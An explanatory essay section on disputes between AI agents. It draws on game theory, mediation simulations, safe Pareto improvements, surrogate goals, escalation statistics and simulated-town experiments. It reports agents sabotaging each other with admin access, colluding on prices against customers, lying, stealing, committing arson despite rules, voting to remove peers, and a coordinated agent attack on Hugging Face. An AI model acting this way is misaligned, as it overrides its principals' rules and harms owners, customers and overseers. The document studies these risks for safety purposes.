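| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | Forgives and cooperates | Cooperates |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
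| 6 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a single mistake can start a feud between two agents that always copy each other's last move. They take turns punishing each other for the last punishment, and average 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Another mistake may end the feud or leave both of them defecting. Even if each move goes wrong only one time in 100, they average 2.25 points in the long run, which is no better than choosing at random. If each agent instead forgives a defection a third of the time, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average, and the long-run average rises to 2.97.

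A rival can exploit forgiveness, though. An agent that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points, but loses 3 in the next round if its partner retaliates. Defecting is therefore worthwhile if the partner retaliates less than two-thirds of the time, so an agent can safely forgive at most a third of defections. If a lone defector got 5.7 points instead of 5, the limit would be a tenth. An agent that could lose everything to a single unanswered move cannot safely forgive at all.

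Agents can also reply to every attack but make each reply milder than the attack before it. If each reply does 80 per cent as much harm as the last, a first attack that does 1 unit of harm leads to 5 units in total. But if both agents overestimate the harm they have suffered by a quarter, their replies stay equally harmful and the feud never dies out.

Forgiveness works best after accidents. An agent with orders to install a Rust program will install it again no matter how often its rivals forgive it. Forgiveness can end a dispute over goals only if there is some arrangement that both agents can leave unchanged, at least for a while.

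### Learning what the other side wants

In the turf war runs that ended in a truce, the agents first had to realise that the others were also following orders. Once they did, a reinstalled program no longer looked like an attack, and the sensible next step was to ask the people who had given the orders.

Talking does not always lead to agreement. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, had pairs of language-model agents argue over a jersey that one had bought from the other online. The issues included a refund, a negative review and an apology, so the dispute was only partly about money. Each of four models held 250 of these conversations with a copy of itself, without a mediator. One agent walked away in 53 per cent of the Gemini 2.0 Flash conversations and in almost none of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet conversations. The Gemini pairs also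 talked the longest, for 11.6 rounds on average.

All four models expressed more anger than people playing the same roles, and Claude expressed the most, at more than twice the human level. An agent's tone is therefore a poor guide to whether it will settle. Some agents also bargained in ways that did not match the priorities in their prompts. Some disputes over values are easy to settle through trades, but these require each side to concede the issue it cares about less, which such agents may not do.

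An agent told of another's orders also has to believe the claim, and an attacker could make the same claim. Anthropic tested how well its models detect lies by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted an honest source. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time even when the lies were frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. In a dispute over a program, an agent can also compare the claim with the other's conduct. A rival that keeps installing a TypeScript backend probably has orders to install one, but this does not show that it is willing to stop.

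### What a mediator can do

A mediator helps the parties find terms but cannot impose them. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models play the parties and a mediator in more than 14,000 simulated mediations of 330 real civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. The mediator heard each side, proposed a solution based on the facts, and then led up to five rounds of bargaining. The researchers counted a mediation as a success if every party accepted the final proposal.

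With no special instructions, 82 per cent of the mediations succeeded. The researchers then told one party, or all of them, to behave in a particular way:

| Behaviour | Success with one such party | Success if all parties behave this way |
|---|---|---|
| Competing | 29% | 11% |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% |
| Compromising | 95% | 99% |
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% |

Most mediations failed if even one party was competitive, meaning determined to win. An agent with a narrow instruction and no other concerns will probably behave this way in a dispute over goals. When mediation succeeded, the agreements varied in quality. Parties rated their satisfaction at 53 out of 100 when they all accommodated each other, compared with 61 when they all collaborated.

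Chen and colleagues also rewrote the disputes to add or strengthen a particular cause. Every such change lowered the success rate of mediation from the original 82 per cent. The rate fell to 68 per cent with outside events such as natural disasters, 47 per cent with a conflict over resources, and 36 per cent with misconduct such as deception. The difference between the last two would fit the idea that grievances about wrongdoing are harder to settle than quarrels over goods, but the researchers did not test whether it could be due to chance, because they compared each cause only with conflicts over information.

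Legal experts compared 20 of the simulated mediations with versions reconstructed by other experts, and judged them about equal on most points. But the agents were playing people, and lost nothing if the case went to court. All the main results come from simulations with a mediator, so they do not show how many of the parties would have settled without one.

### An arbiter who can change the orders

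An arbiter can impose a decision. If the agents follow instructions, a human arbiter can even change what they want, which no court can do to human parties. If the owner of the backend chooses Go and tells the Rust and TypeScript agents to stop, the agents' goals are no longer incompatible.

Anthropic used an AI arbiter in an experiment without conflicting goals. It asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each finding was new and valid. Groups of Mythos Preview agents worked productively and found 266 flaws. But this arbiter only had to judge facts. A program's code doesn't determine whether its owner would prefer it in Go or Rust, so an AI arbiter settling that dispute would have to ask the owner or guess.

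Human arbiters are slow. If two agents make one hostile move a minute between them and a person takes eight hours to answer, the agents will have made 480 moves by then. They need to stop as soon as they ask for a decision, but a pause favours the agent whose version is running. That agent can wait, and a rival that expects a pause has a reason to install its own version just before the pause starts. A platform could remove this advantage by restoring whatever was running before the dispute began, as long as it has kept a usable copy.

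The people behind the agents may also disagree. If two companies share a system and each tells its agent to carry on, the arbiter needs authority over both, as the owner of the platform might have. Otherwise, referring the dispute to humans only turns it into a dispute between companies. That may still be an improvement, because companies usually act more slowly and can use contracts and courts.

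### Norms, reputation and recourse

A norm can determine who gives way without anybody judging the merits of the dispute. Suppose the agents in the commitment game, where each can hold firm or yield, have a norm that whoever started work first holds firm and the other yields. If both follow it, the first agent gets 3 and the second gets 1. Neither gains by breaking the norm alone, because the first would get 2 by yielding and the second would get −10 by holding firm. The norm can work even if it is unfair, but both agents have to know it and agree about who started first.

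Reputation deters bad behaviour by giving it later consequences. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a lone defector gains 2 once, then loses 2 in every later encounter with somebody who knows about it and refuses to cooperate. An agent therefore gains overall from defecting unless it expects at least one such encounter. An agent that exists for a single four-hour job, under a name that nobody will see again, expects none. Permanent identities would help, but only if others acted on what they knew. When Tewolde and colleagues told players how new partners had behaved before, cooperation remained low.

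Agents have less need to retaliate when they have recourse. An agent that expects a platform to restore its deleted work has less reason to disable the account of whoever deleted it. If the work is worth 1 and the agent has an 80 per cent chance of getting it back, its expected loss from a deletion is 0.2, so it should risk no more than that on preventing the deletion by force.

Anthropic says that no reputation, court or colleague who remembers them currently keeps agents in check. In its view, such institutions change what people gain by lying or by ignoring an honest witness, rather than making them better judges of the truth. Agents have read about these institutions but have not lived under them. Anthropic adds that people often hold long meetings before they act, whereas explaining something takes an agent about as much effort as doing it, and anyone can copy an agent or give it a different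 job. Rules that work because people value their time and careers may therefore fail with agents.

But agents can establish norms quickly when it is profitable. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers in a pricing game with identical wholesale prices. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they still used a public price list to match each other's prices to the penny. The agents avoided a price war at their customers' expense, so peace between agents is not always good for others.

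### Keeping agents apart

Separating agents ends a dispute if each only wants its own copy. It can also prevent clashes between agents that share a goal, as when the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents in Anthropic's game experiment kept mostly to their own files. But separated agents lose much of the benefit of working together. In that experiment, only the Sonnet 5 agents wrote a lot of code in each other's files and still got most of their changes into the game, which suggests that some agents can share work.

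When agents want the same object in incompatible states, nobody can separate them, but the system's owner can limit their permissions. If the system makes a backup every hour and no agent can delete the backups, the agents can destroy at most an hour's work at a time. Unlike forgiveness or communication, this limit does not depend on the agents' judgement or goodwill. It does depend on the owner having thought of the right restrictions. Permissions also can't rule out all damage, because an agent that has to replace a backend needs enough access to break it.

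Limits on harm can also make fights more frequent, because agents settle partly out of fear of damage. As in the basic bargaining example, the less a fight harms the agents, the narrower the range of settlements that both prefer to fighting.

### Milder fights that agents still fear

The commitment game shows how serious this effect can be. Suppose that restrictions raise each agent's payoff when both hold firm from −10 to −1, and that both agents know it. If *q* is the probability that the other agent will hold firm, holding firm is now worth −*q* + 3(1 − *q*), and the value of yielding is unchanged. Holding firm is therefore better whenever *q* is below 1/3, instead of 1/12. Agents with accurate beliefs hold firm a third of the time, so both hold firm in one encounter in nine. Their average payoff drops from 1.92 to 1.67, which leaves both worse off even though each fight does less harm.

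They would do better if the real loss were 1 but they bargained as if it were still 10:

| Real payoff if both are firm | Payoff they use when bargaining | How often each is firm | Collisions | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 144 | 1.92 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 9 | 1.67 |
| −1 | −10 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 144 | 1.98 |

Making collisions milder helps only a little when agents have accurate beliefs about each other, because they rarely collide, but it helps much more when they misjudge each other. In the race where both agents tried to bind themselves within the first two minutes, they lost an average of 7 each. With the milder collision and the same behaviour, they would lose only 0.25 each.

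*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change that leaves no party worse off, however the bargaining would have gone without it. The parties therefore do not need to predict the outcome or agree on what would be fair.

In one example, two countries want the same desert, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to claim it by force. If both claim it, war gives each country −3. If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The countries could instead forbid their representatives to raise an army, but reward them as if two unarmed claims were as bad as a war. The representatives then face the same choice as before and should make the same decisions. Whenever they would have started a war, both now make unarmed claims, which in reality leaves each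 country with 1.

Neither country can safely do this alone, because the other could send its army against an undefended neighbour. Each therefore has to make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one.

Two agents fighting over a backend could hold their fight on a copy of the server and install the winner's version on the real one. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this a simulated conflict, and compares safe Pareto improvements to replacing a battle with single combat. A simulated conflict suits indivisible issues because nobody has to split the program. But each agent must have about the same chance of winning as in a real fight, or the agent whose chances are worse in the simulation will refuse.

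### Giving a threat a harmless target

A related idea is the surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will target that goal with threats instead of something important. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) gives the example of Alice, who fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If Bob then threatens to make the sphere instead and Alice refuses to pay, he can carry out his threat without killing anyone.

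Surrogate goals are meant to make failed threats harmless, not to protect agents from extortion. An agent may still give in, because it takes a threat against its surrogate goal as seriously as one against its original goal. For example, a software agent might treat a threat to delete a worthless decoy file as seriously as a threat to delete its principal's database.

The new threat has to be about as attractive to Bob as the old one. If it is less attractive, he will keep threatening Alice's life or punish her for making the change. If it is more attractive, he will make more threats. Baumann notes that this could easily happen, because death threats are illegal and threats to make a platinum sphere are not.

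This balance is hard to get right when each side has private information. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) that Alice may not know how difficult each threat would be for Bob to carry out. To be safe, she can make the sphere a more tempting target, but this weakens her bargaining position. She also has to convince Bob that she really cares about spheres. People usually judge what others care about by their actions, but Alice would rather not waste effort preventing spheres when nobody is threatening to make one. An AI system whose goals others could inspect might avoid this problem.

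### Why would the other side agree?

An agent may refuse a safe Pareto improvement because it fears losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, studied whether it has reason to. In their model, agents submit programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default, such as always holding firm, and may also have a routine for renegotiating:

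1. The program checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If it can't, the program follows its default.
2. If it can, the program works out what the two defaults would do together.
3. If the result is wasteful, each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead, all of them at least as good for both agents.
4. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. If they do not, both follow their defaults.

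The renegotiation routine only replaces outcomes that are bad for both agents, and it never changes how a program treats another program that cannot renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that others will not treat an agent more harshly for having the routine. Under this assumption, an agent loses nothing by adding it and may gain.

The agents could still disagree about which better outcome to choose and so face the original bargaining problem again. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, each agent can still be sure of at least the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient outcome. In the commitment game, this is the 1 that an agent gets by yielding to a firm rival. Two firm agents would therefore get at least 1 each instead of −10. An agent can safely agree to give its rival this minimum because the rival could have got as much by yielding.

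But the guarantee also removes the danger that kept agents from holding firm. Against a firm rival, an agent now gets 1 whether it holds firm or yields. Against a rival that yields, it gets 3 by holding firm and only 2 by yielding. If the agents make the same demands as before, the guarantee raises their average from 1.92 to 1.99. If both respond to the new incentive, they always hold firm and may get just 1 each.

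The Center on Long-Term Risk, which employed all three researchers when they wrote the paper, treats this as a serious problem. It says the 2024 procedure invites exploitation because it offers the guarantee to any program with the routine. It proposes offering the guarantee only to agents whose demands are no higher than they would have been without it. The Center thinks this works but has not yet confirmed it formally.

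It also leaves open what "no higher" should mean. Suppose an agent demands 60 per cent of something whether or not its rival accepts the guarantee, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known in advance that the rival would refuse. The rival loses nothing by accepting, yet the prospect of a guarantee has still raised the agent's demand. If the rival then refuses, a real conflict is more likely than if the guarantee had never been an option.

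Any such condition requires agents to know what others would have demanded in a situation that never happened. They can work this out by reading another agent's code if it is a short, readable program, but not if it is a language model. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that are easier to check, because anyone who watches the game can see whether an agent has broken them. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. For example, an agent on a shared machine could promise not to disable a rival's account, and others could check the logs to see whether it had. But detecting a broken promise afterwards will not deter an agent if nobody can penalise it.

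The Center expects advanced AI systems to adopt safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers could accidentally rule these improvements out. For example, a developer might, for good safety reasons, forbid an AI system to change its goals without human approval. This would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it cannot reach anyone. The Center is still planning its tests of how current models handle these ideas, but its researchers have found models mostly poor at reasoning about them.

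Safe Pareto improvements also depend on both sides disliking the damage. An agent that wants its rival to suffer for a past wrong would not see a harmless substitute for the fight as an improvement, because the substitute spares the rival.

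## When does a dispute become severe?

Most disputes between agents can stay small while a few do nearly all the harm. How often disputes escalate is therefore a poor guide to how severe the worst ones become, and vice versa.

### A model of rare, large disputes

Suppose a dispute starts with 1 unit of harm. With probability *q* somebody takes a further step, which multiplies the harm by *m*, and otherwise the dispute ends. The same thing happens after every step. The chance of exactly *n* further steps is (1 − *q*)*q*<sup>*n*</sup>, and the harm is then *m*<sup>*n*</sup>. As long as *qm* is below 1, the average final harm is

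(1 − *q*) / (1 − *qm*).

If *q* = 0.4 and *m* = 2, 60 per cent of disputes stop at one unit of harm, and 97 per cent end with 8 units or less. The average is 3 units. But about one dispute in 10,000 continues for at least ten further steps and causes at least 1,024 units of harm. Those disputes account for 11 per cent of all harm.

In Richardson's equations, two disputes that start alike end alike. Here they can end very differently by luck, and small changes in *q* matter a great deal. The table keeps *m* at 2:

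| Chance of a further step (*q*) | Average final harm | Disputes with ten or more further steps | Their share of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1 in 9.8 million | 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 in 9,500 | 11% |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | 1 in 2,900 | 35% |
| 0.49 | 25.5 | 1 in 1,250 | 82% |
| 0.5 | No limit | 1 in 1,024 | Nearly all |

As *q* rises from 0.4 to 0.49, the share of disputes that escalate at all grows only from 40 to 49 per cent, but the average harm grows more than eightfold. When *qm* reaches 1, the average harm is infinite. A running average of the harm would then tend to rise for as long as disputes continued, because sooner or later one would be bad enough to outweigh the earlier ones.

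The harm from a real dispute is limited because agents can only destroy what they can reach. Well below the threshold, the size of this limit hardly affects the average harm. At *q* = 0.4, the average is 2.8 if a dispute can do at most 1,024 units of harm, and 3.0 if it can do about a million. At *q* = 0.6, the same increase in the limit raises the average from 17 to 113. Restricting what agents can destroy therefore helps most when they are prone to escalate.

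Tests can easily miss the worst disputes. Anthropic ran the turf war experiment 120 times for each model. If each step in a dispute had a 40 per cent chance of leading to another (*q* = 0.4), 120 runs would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including a dispute with ten further steps. A tester would need roughly 28,600 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

The model's weakest assumption is that *q* stays constant. People are more likely to notice a dispute as the damage grows. If someone steps in once the harm reaches 16 units, and this lowers *q* from 0.4 to 0.2, only one dispute in 610,000 gets through ten steps. But *q* may rise if the parties have already lost a lot or a deadline is close.

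### What the sizes of wars suggest

In *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (1960), Richardson also sorted deadly quarrels from 1820 to 1945 by the number of people killed, from single murders to world wars. The two world wars accounted for about 60 per cent of the deaths. Quarrels that killed one to three people accounted for the next largest share, and everything in between accounted for less than a quarter.

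Later researchers measured how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. Lars-Erik Cederman, in *Modeling the Size of Wars* (2003), found that wars between states with ten times as many deaths were only about 2.6 times rarer. Aaron Clauset's *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018) gives about 3.4 for the larger wars. In the model above, disputes with ten times as much harm are 21 times rarer at *q* = 0.4, and ten times rarer at the threshold where average harm becomes unlimited. By this measure, wars are well past the threshold. If each step of escalation doubled the deaths, Cederman's figure would mean that three in four steps led to another.

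That translation is only illustrative, because wars can show the same pattern without growing by steps of this kind. Cederman reproduced the pattern in a simulation where states attacked their neighbours, and each conquest upset the local balance of power and could set off further wars. The data also cover only conflicts that killed at least about 1,000 people in battle, so they leave out quarrels that governments settled before that point.

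Researchers disagree about whether large wars have become less likely since 1945. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has long been declining. Clauset examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and calculated that the relative calm since the Second World War would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could distinguish it from luck. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels*, considered wars of all sizes, not just the largest, and found a shift towards less deadly wars, most likely around 1950. These results don't quite contradict each other, because Clauset showed only that the record is too short to establish whether the largest wars have become less likely.

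Nobody has a comparable record for AI agents. Such a record could accumulate much faster, because agents may have more disputes in a day than states have in a century. But developers replace their models every few months, and a long period without a severe dispute under one model may be little help in predicting how the next will behave. If the sizes of agents' disputes are distributed roughly as those of wars are, a year without a severe dispute is weak evidence of safety.

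### What gives a dispute room to grow

The most harm a dispute can cause depends on whether the agents can take actions that nobody can undo. The Wikipedia bots fought for years but did little damage because they could only make edits that others could reverse. The Claude agents in the turf war had administrative access and soon used it for sabotage. The comparison is imperfect because the bots were also much simpler programs, but even if they had been more hostile, they would not have had the access to do what the Claude agents did.

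A dispute is also more severe the further its damage spreads. If two agents wreck a program that nobody uses, the harm stops there, but if a thousand businesses depend on it, their customers suffer too. OpenAI's agents showed in their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face that agents can coordinate in large numbers and break into systems far outside their own task, although they were working together rather than in dispute.

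Large numbers of agents are most dangerous when they all behave alike. Suppose 100 companies each run a pair of agents that has a 1 per cent chance of a severe dispute this year. If the pairs are independent, the expected number of severe disputes is one, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in ten million. If all the pairs use the same model and a single flaw triggers disputes in all of them at once, the expected number is still one, but there is a 1 per cent chance of 100 simultaneous disputes, more than anyone would have the staff or backups to handle.

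Anderson describes two ways in which copies of a model might go wrong together. A bad idea could spread through the agents' messages, or many agents could encounter the same trigger in a shared place, such as a company's central code repository. He therefore recommends that the AI systems monitoring agents come from a different model family. Anderson cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to control, though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate. He is concerned about copies misbehaving together, but their similarity could also lead them all to stand down.

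A dispute is also more likely to keep growing if the parties cannot leave and have nobody to appeal to. In the model, an exit or an arbiter lowers *q*. The turf war agents had neither, and Anthropic did not test a version with either, so we can't tell from the experiment how much difference one would have made.

### Flash wars

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. Automated trading programs had been selling to one another in response to each other's sales. According to a joint report by the two American market regulators, prices began to recover after the Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

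The defence analyst Paul Scharre, in *Army of None* (2018), discusses the military equivalent, a "flash war", in which automated systems on opposing sides react to each other faster than their commanders can follow. Researchers who study conflict between AGIs include flash wars among the ways such a conflict could become catastrophic. Between two companies' security agents, one might go like this:

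1. Agent A scans a partner's network for weaknesses, as its instructions require.
2. Agent B classifies the scan as the start of an attack and blocks all of A's traffic, including customers' orders.
3. A concludes that somebody has taken over the partner's network, and disables the accounts that B uses.
4. B has orders to stop intruders at their source, and begins shutting down A's servers.

If each step takes a second, the servers are off before anyone has read the first alert. Speed makes the dispute worse because people have no time to step in, even if neither agent becomes more willing to retaliate. In the model, having a person step in at 16 units of harm made the largest disputes 64 times rarer, but that benefit disappears entirely if ten steps take ten seconds.

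The 2010 crash ended well for reasons that might not apply to a fight between agents. A single exchange had authority over everyone who traded on it and could pause them all at once. The worst trades could also be cancelled, but no one can undo an explosion or recover a deleted database that has no backup. A pause would also be less useful in a dispute over goals, because the agents would still disagree when it ended, whereas the trading programs were not in a dispute.

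No one has reported a flash war, and a dispute can become severe without escalating quickly. The world wars took years, and the people who ran them had plenty of time to think.

### Threats aimed at what the other side values most

A dispute can become severe when an agent carries out a threat after its target refuses to give in. In most fights, damage is a by-product, because each side wants to win something and usually prefers to win it intact. An agent making a threat, however, deliberately chooses an outcome that would be bad enough for the target to make it give in.

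Suppose agent A threatens agent B to get something worth 1 to A, and carrying out the threat would lower A's payoff by 0.5. If B gives in with probability *p*, the threat is worth *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) to A, so A gains by making it whenever *p* is above one third. The harm to B matters to A only because a worse threat makes B more likely to give in, so A has a reason to threaten something far worse than the demand is worth. If B gives in 99 times out of 100 but loses 1,000 the other time, B's average loss from carried-out threats is 10 per threat, ten times what the demand is worth to A.

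Researchers who work on preventing extreme suffering worry about threats being carried out. If an agent, or the people it represents, cares about the welfare of others, a rival can threaten to make those others suffer, even though they have no part in the dispute. Some of these researchers also think that advanced AI could create very large numbers of minds capable of suffering, so a carried-out threat could cause far more suffering than anything in human history. Whether software could suffer is an open question, but such threats could also target people and animals.

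A threatener gains nothing by carrying out a threat after the target has refused, so it will do so only if it committed itself beforehand or cares about its reputation. Others have little reason to threaten a target known never to give in. Surrogate goals might make a failed threat harmless. In Payne's crisis games, models threatened cities much more often than they attacked them. This suggests that carried-out threats would be rare, but each could be so bad that their rarity is only partly reassuring. The worry rests on theory, and there is no direct evidence about how advanced AI systems would behave here.

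### Simulated towns run by different models

*EMERGENCE WORLD*, published by the start-up Emergence AI in May 2026, describes how badly a group of agents can do. It covers five simulated towns, each with ten agents that lived there for up to about two weeks. Every agent had a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator. The towns differed only in the models behind the agents. Four towns used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture of all four.

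The agents used up energy and had to earn more by acting. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company's research paper on the experiment, reports that an agent died if its energy ran out or if the others voted to remove it. Proposals needed 70 per cent of the vote to pass. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three.

| Models in the town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
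|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days |
| All four | 352 | 3 |

Fighting may have contributed to the collapse of the Grok town, but the figures do not support the idea that its agents fought each other to death. The Grok and Gemini towns had almost the same crime rate, about 46 crimes a day, yet all the Gemini agents survived. The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crimes, but all died because they neglected what they needed to do to survive. A punch could not kill an agent, and crime could kill only indirectly, for example if a thief took the credits that another agent needed.

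The agents' quarrels were also mostly unlike disputes over goals, because the agents competed for energy and credits and their roles did not conflict. Akkil and colleagues checked suspected lies against the town's accounts and found that in about four in five of the confirmed lies, an agent claimed to have no credits left when it still had some. The Claude town, which had no recorded crimes, had the most, with 18. A larger supply of credits would have removed the reason for lying about them.

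The uneven spread of the violence is more relevant to severity. In the mixed town, two agents running on Gemini committed 216 of the 237 crimes that Akkil and colleagues counted, or 91 per cent. The company had earlier reported 352 crimes for this town, and the difference is unexplained. One of the two agents, Mira, later cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Crime in the town levelled off when seven of its ten agents died, possibly because few agents were left rather than because the survivors showed restraint.

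Emergence AI draws a broader conclusion, that safe agents can learn bad habits from others. Its evidence is that Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but not in their own. However, the two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three crimes in 8,168 actions. The Grok agents' behaviour changed more, and for the better. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Agents probably do affect one another, but one run per town isn't enough to show that mixing them makes them behave worse.

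Akkil and colleagues also suggest that early signs could warn of a bad outcome, since the towns had clearly diverged within the first week, though a warning after a week would have come too late for the Grok town.

The company ran each town several times and says that the general pattern held, but it reports figures from only one run of each. It used cheaper versions of the models and makes no causal claims about them. It also has an interest in the result. In *Emergence CEO Satya Nitta on making AI agents safe for enterprise use*, the company's head told Mishra that no safeguards inside a model would be enough and recommended the company's own approach, which uses mathematical checks to constrain what agents can do. The towns illustrate one part of that argument. The simulation gave agents a tool for setting fire to buildings, and they used it despite a written rule against it. Software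 that refused to run the tool would have prevented the fires.

*AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a second experiment, in September, in which the company ran seven worlds for 16 days and subjected the agents to phishing attacks and misinformation. In one scenario, agents accepted false claims from other agents without checking them and voted to "kill" another agent. If that account is right, letting a group make decisions collectively does not always limit the harm. A vote can settle a dispute, but when it can also delete one of the parties, a false rumour is enough to cause irreversible harm. Barkley does not say how often this happened, and the company staged the misinformation itself.

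### Do agents with different goals mostly leave each other alone?

The opposing view is that severe conflict is unusual where powerful parties with different goals live side by side. In nature, such parties mostly help, avoid or, most often, ignore each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves hunt rodents among their young, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone. People and jellyfish keep out of each other's way. Humans could destroy many species they barely think about, but have never had a reason to try.

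Human rivals often behave similarly. Large companies, and even criminal gangs, usually find it more profitable to look for new markets or divide up old ones than to destroy each other. Destroying a rival also tends to get harder as it goes on, because the survivors hide, adapt and retaliate. People who hold this view add that more capable agents need not be more likely to try to destroy each other, because greater ability makes it easier to attack a rival but also easier to avoid one or find something to trade. AI agents can also talk to each other, so they can arrange trades that humans can't arrange with ants.

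This is a good reason to doubt that different goals lead to war by default. But the argument was about advanced AI and humans, and it applies only partly to agents that want the same object in incompatible states. People and jellyfish can avoid each other because neither needs the other's part of the sea to be different, but three agents told to rewrite the same backend, each in a different language, cannot. An agent also cannot be indifferent to others if its goal concerns what they do. The comparison works best for agents whose goals barely overlap, which are also the agents least likely to have a dispute.

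Counting species also makes peace look more common than it is among real rivals. Most pairs of species never meet, so their failure to fight is not evidence of peace between rivals. Ecologists have long observed that when two species depend on the same limited resource in the same way, one often displaces the other. Species that died out after losing such contests are missing from the count. Indifference can also be deadly, and many rainforest species died out when people cleared land for other purposes.

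Today's arrangements also took time to develop. Monkeys and wolves had many generations to learn what to expect from each other, and the groups that got it wrong left fewer descendants. Gangs and companies learn faster, but they too rely on long acquaintance and on members who fear being killed or ruined. New AI agents may meet as strangers and have only a few hours to work out an arrangement.

Greater ability also probably changes the odds that a dispute becomes severe. It makes both attack and cooperation easier, but not necessarily equally or at the same time. Agents may learn to do serious damage before they learn to make reliable agreements.

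Even if the opposing view is right that few disputes turn out badly, those few can cause most of the harm. In the model at *q* = 0.49, just over half of disputes never escalate and 97 per cent stop within four further steps, but 82 per cent of the harm comes from about one dispute in 1,250. Human history shows the same pattern. Most pairs of states have never fought each other, but Richardson found that two wars caused more than half of all the deaths he counted.
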